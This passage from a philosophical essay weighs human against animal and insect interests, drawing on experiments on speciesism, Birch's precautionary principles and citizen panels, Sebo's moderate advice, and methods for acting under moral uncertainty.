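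Singer can't easily say that natural selection made us loyal to all humans, either. He argues in the same paper that caring about others merely because they belong to our species brings no evolutionary advantage, since selection between species is too slow and rare to have much effect. Natural selection could still explain why we care so little about ants, since our ancestors never exchanged favors with them. But if adults put any human stranger before any number of animals, they may have learned to do so while growing up.

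### Experiments on humans and animals

In two preregistered studies (with plans recorded in advance), Wilks and Caviola (2021), in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, asked 622 people, adults and children aged five to nine, whether to save some number of humans or some number of dogs or pigs. Children often chose to save several dogs over one human, and many valued a dog's life as much as a human's. They valued pigs less, but most still chose to save ten pigs over one human. Almost all the adults chose to save one human even over a hundred animals.

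On the earlier estimates, eight pigs have more future welfare to lose than the stranger, so most of the children were closer to impartial addition than the adults were. That isn't much evidence that the children are right, because a six-year-old may not understand how much an adult loses by dying. But the result suggests that people learn at least some of their preference for humans. According to the Association for Psychological Science, the researchers think strong speciesism might be less common in cultures with more vegetarians.

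Adults might have learned to give animals less weight because of their species, or they might have come to care more about mental abilities. A unitarian would regard the first change as a prejudice, while Kagan could regard the second as moral progress. To separate these explanations, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Speciesist*, gave children and adults in the United States and Spain dilemmas about humans and monkeys whose mental abilities also varied.

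A larger set of experiments concerned adults' views about sacrificing a few to save many. Caviola, Kahane and colleagues (2020), in *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?*, ran ten studies with 4,662 participants. They wanted to know which of several moral views best matches people's judgments:

| View | Harm a few humans to save more humans? | Harm a few animals to save more animals? | Harm animals to save humans? |
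|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kant's view | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same strict rights for every species | No | No | No |
| Nozick's "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Levels of status, with equally strict rules at each level | No | No | Yes |
| Levels of status, with weaker rules at lower levels | Hardest to justify | Easier to justify | Yes |

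The last view fit best. Participants thought it more acceptable to harm a few animals to save more animals than to harm a few humans to save more humans, but they didn't judge the animal cases by numbers alone. They objected most to harming humans, followed by dogs, chimpanzees, pigs and inanimate objects. Intelligence and kinship with humans don't easily explain why dogs rank above chimpanzees, so affection and familiarity probably matter too.

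Part of the difference between humans and animals arose because participants thought animals suffer less and have simpler minds. But a difference remained when the researchers described animals as more mentally able and more capable of suffering than some humans, and even when participants felt closer to the animals. Caviola and colleagues conclude that speciesism accounts for some of the difference.

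An essay on the website Reducing Suffering offers another possible explanation. Utilitarians have good reasons to follow strict rules about harming people, and many of these reasons apply only to human societies. For example, if surgeons killed patients for their organs, frightened people would avoid hospitals, but pigs don't change their behavior when a farmer kills a sick pig to protect the herd. Someone who protects humans more strictly for this reason isn't giving human interests extra weight. Telling participants that an animal is intelligent or suffers intensely wouldn't remove this reason.

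It's also unclear how well people's answers to imaginary dilemmas predict what they would do. Caviola and colleagues describe an experiment by Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets in which participants believed that five mice were about to receive a painful shock, and could press a button to send it to a single mouse instead. When participants faced real mice in cages, 84 percent pressed the button. When the researchers only described the situation, 66 percent said they would.

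The bystander would harm a human to save animals by sending the trolley at the stranger, and none of the dilemmas in the table involves doing that. Wilks and Caviola asked about cases closer to this one, but with a hundred animals at most.

### What the experiments can show

Kahane and Caviola (2022) consider whether findings of this kind might debunk common intuitions about the moral status of animals. A finding debunks an intuition if it shows that people would have the intuition whether or not it was true.

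The experiments can at least show that someone is mistaken about her own reasons. Suppose a woman says that she puts humans first only because their minds are richer. If she still puts them first when told that the animal's mind is richer, richness of mind isn't her only reason. This is a problem for her defense of human priority. But someone like Steinbock, who doubts that anyone can find a difference of this kind between every human and every animal, could accept the finding without changing her view.

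Evidence that people favour humans, or that they learn to, can't show that species is morally irrelevant. If being human did matter, we would expect people to give it some weight. Learning a belief doesn't make it false either. Children have to learn arithmetic, and many have to learn that they shouldn't hit their brothers.

How people learned to put humans first affects how far we should trust that judgment. A child who asks why her family eats pigs gets the answer from people who eat them. They have an interest in believing that pigs matter much less than humans, and would probably say so even if it were false. This is a good reason to be suspicious of confident judgments about pigs. It is a weaker reason to distrust the judgment that a human should come before ants, since most families gain little from ants' low status.

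### Why someone might reject the theory instead

The philosopher G. E. Moore answered skeptics about the external world by holding up his hands. He was more certain that he had hands than of any premise in an argument that he didn't. Someone could likewise be more certain that the bystander should save the stranger than of any principle that implies she should kill him.

The principles also have to be true together. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong list four claims that Sebo thinks have a real chance of being true:

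- Insects matter morally for their own sake, and so perhaps do microbes and some AI systems.
- All beings that matter have an equal stake in life, so the best possible ant life is as weighty as the best possible elephant life.
- We can combine the value of different beings' welfare.
- Equal interests have equal value, whatever the species and however far in the future.

If all four are true, two ants are enough to outweigh the stranger. But each claim can have a good chance of being true without all four having a good chance together. Suppose someone gives each claim a 70 percent chance and treats them as independent. The chance that all of them are true is

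$$0.7^4 \approx 0.24$$

so she can find every one of them likely and still think that the conclusion is probably false.

A defender of the verdict can answer that certainty is a poor guide in unfamiliar cases. Sebo writes in *The Moral Circle* that our moral faculties are outdated. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong ask whether they might be as unreliable here as our feel for throwing rocks would be for predicting photons near a black hole. The comparison is fair for judgments about ten million ants, but physicists can check their equations against observations. Nobody can observe whether ten million ants matter more than one human, so if our intuitions fail in such cases, we have little else to check the principles against.

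The principles also depend on intuitions whose origins we can question. By Singer's own account, the idea of fairness may have grown out of animals' habit of picking parasites off each other and shunning those who didn't return the favor. If an evolutionary origin discredits an idea, equal consideration of interests is suspect too. Singer suggests that two thousand years of Christianity have shaped our intuitions about abortion and euthanasia. But Christian teaching also helped spread the belief that all people have equal worth.

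Singer wants to separate judgments that we owe to our evolutionary and cultural history from those with a rational basis. He could add that natural selection favors concern for relatives and allies, not equal concern for strangers and pigs, so anyone who arrives at equal concern has probably reasoned her way there. That seems partly right. But to get from "my pain matters" to "a pig's pain matters equally", she has to assume that we should treat like cases alike, and evolution and culture also shaped her sense of what makes cases alike.

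An emotional reaction can be reliable. *The Epistemology of Ethical Intuitions* cites Woodward and Allman for the view that such reactions are harmless shortcuts. For example, an experienced nurse may sense that a patient is in danger before she can say why. But she has learned from seeing which patients got worse, and nobody has had that kind of feedback about trading humans for ants.

Another objection to Singer is that if we may not test a theory against our intuitions about cases, no verdict could count against it, however terrible. Take the theory that we should make all animals suffer as much as possible. It is simple, consistent and impartial between species. Birch mentions it as a view outside the range of reasonable disagreement, and surely it is, but the obvious reason to reject it is that it seems horrible. If an intuition is enough to reject that theory, a utilitarian can't object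 to every use of intuition against her own.

Singer doesn't avoid intuitions himself. In *On the Appeal to Intuitions in Ethics*, he writes that it has always seemed to him "so evidently erroneous" to test theories against them, which is also a report of how something seems. He doesn't object to a broad version of reflective equilibrium that lets us give up all our ordinary moral beliefs, though he thinks it is hardly a distinctive method any more. The dispute is therefore about how much weight to give judgments about cases relative to general principles.

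In *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions*, Schwitzgebel invites readers who dislike the verdict to consider that classical utilitarianism may be mistaken. One commenter replies that the verdict also follows from a weaker view, beneficentrism, on which promoting the general welfare is deeply important. But beneficentrism doesn't seem to entail the verdict, because someone can care deeply about the general welfare and still deny that tiny amounts of it add up without limit, or that we may kill a person to increase it.

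### Birch's precautions

In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch looks for rules that people can share without first agreeing on a moral theory. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong review his book together with Sebo's *The Moral Circle* and *Animals, Robots, Gods* by the anthropologist Webb Keane. They set out Birch's three principles roughly as follows:

1. We should avoid causing gratuitous suffering to sentient beings, whether on purpose or through recklessness or negligence.
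2. If a being is a sentience candidate, it is reckless or negligent to put it at risk of suffering without considering which precautions would be proportionate.
3. Informed, inclusive and democratic processes should decide what is proportionate, and should revisit the decision when important new evidence appears.

Suffering isn't gratuitous if it happens during a defensible activity despite proportionate precautions, so whether suffering is gratuitous depends mostly on what "proportionate" means. Birch suggests that a panel of ordinary citizens could debate whether a proposed measure is permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, reasonably necessary, and consistent with how society treats similar risks. A rule requiring restaurants to stun crabs before boiling them would probably pass these four tests, since it could prevent a great deal of pain at little cost.

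Birch's first example is Kate Bainbridge, whose doctors wrongly thought she was unconscious and intubated her without sedation for months. He argues that denying the sentience of beings that have it tends to do terrible harm, while treating unfeeling beings as sentient is often less harmful and easier to control. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that an ordinary calculation would have justified sedating Bainbridge, without a special rule of caution. Caution can also favor either side, as it can in the trolley case. It supports restricting fishing if we most want to protect fish, but waiting for strong evidence of harm if we most want to protect liberty, as Mill did.

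The panels have practical problems. Birch proposes 150 to 450 members. If 300 people spoke for five minutes each, one round would take 25 hours, without any time for replies. The science is technical, each measure might need its own panel, and whoever chose the options for discussion would have much of the power. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong admit that the obvious alternatives, such as leaving everything to politicians or scientists, are unappealing too.

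Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's more serious charge is that panels of humans would favor humans. London has far more animals than people, and many insects and other animals die there each year. No ordinary panel would consider it proportionate to demolish the city to save them, and Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong ask why not. The panel might answer that destroying millions of homes is impermissible in principle, but then humans come first because of the panel members' own values. Birch allows panels to include representatives of animals but doesn't require them to. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine a more radical Birch who keeps the principles, concludes that human panels would violate them, and gives humans much lower priority.

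The best reply is that the panels have a different job from an impartial judge's. They make rules that people must obey, and people are more likely to obey rules they had some say in. A law that gave insects priority without public consent would probably not survive the next election, and might make people hostile to animals in general. Slow persuasion can also work. A 2021 report by Birch and colleagues on sentience in octopuses, crabs and their relatives appears to have changed British policy.

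Consent from humans can't make a rule fair to beings who have no vote. Voters in many places once approved of slavery, and that didn't justify it. A human panel's decision can show what a society is willing to do for crabs without showing how much crabs matter.

### Modest advice from radical principles

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it striking that all three books reach moderate conclusions. Birch leaves decisions to democratic panels, and Keane warns against well-meaning reformers who interfere with other people's ways of life. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply to Keane that a culture can thrive by its own standards and still be terrible for some who live in it, including animals.

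Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong challenge Sebo most strongly. In one of his chapter titles, Sebo tells us to assume that a being matters if it might matter, yet he thinks he needn't devote his life to the microbes in his body. He recommends policies that benefit both humans and animals, and some sacrifices for animals "while still meeting our own needs". Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong compare this with advising a murderous slave owner to beat his slaves slightly less often. They grant that a gentle approach may sometimes work best, but they find it not completely frank.

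The comparison assumes that we know as much about insects as we do about slavery. Nobody should be unsure whether enslaved people can suffer or whether their suffering counts. Sebo is giving advice to people who don't know whether insects feel anything and may reasonably doubt that small amounts of welfare add up. He could say his advice is moderate because he is unsure, not because he is hiding his real view. This answer is much weaker for hens, whose suffering is far less doubtful.

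### Acting without knowing which theory is true

Whether uncertainty supports moderation depends on how we act on it. Suppose a foundation can spend $10 million on either a program for people or a program for insects. Its director gives a 90 percent chance to a view that values the human program at 100 units and the insect program at zero. She gives a 10 percent chance to impartial addition, which also values the human program at 100 units but values the insect program at 125,000.

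She could multiply the value of each program on each view by the chance that the view is true. The insect program then scores 12,500 and the human program 100, so she should spend everything on insects. The same holds even if she gives impartial addition only a one-in-a-thousand chance. Under this method, doubt makes her more radical, because the view with the most at stake outweighs the rest, much as the mugger's enormous promises outweigh the small chance that he will keep them.

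One problem is that the method assumes a unit of value on one view equals a unit on the other. If the views share no scale, she could score the better program on each view at 1 and the other at 0. The human program then scores 0.9 and the insect program 0.1, and she should spend everything on people. But these scores leave out that far more is at stake on one view than on the other.

She could also divide the money in proportion to her confidence in each view, giving $9 million to people and $1 million to insects. This is the only one of the three methods that gives a moderate answer. It is like a bargain in which each view's influence depends on how likely it is to be true. A critic can object that some of the money is certain to go to the wrong program, whichever view is true, though the director can reply that some is also certain to go to the right one.

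Sebo recommends moderation on more practical grounds. He thinks most people in most situations should follow a mixture of moral rules, some about consequences and some about rights, virtues and relationships. Utilitarians sometimes have to respect rights to promote welfare, and defenders of rights sometimes have to promote welfare to protect rights. A mixture also lets people who disagree about theory work together on policy.

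Moderation may also preserve the chance to change course. If humans let other beings replace them and the theory behind that decision turned out to be false, nobody could bring humanity back. A donor who spends a little on insects this year can spend more next year if the evidence improves. But if the verdict is true, waiting allows animals to suffer in the meantime, and nobody can undo that harm either.
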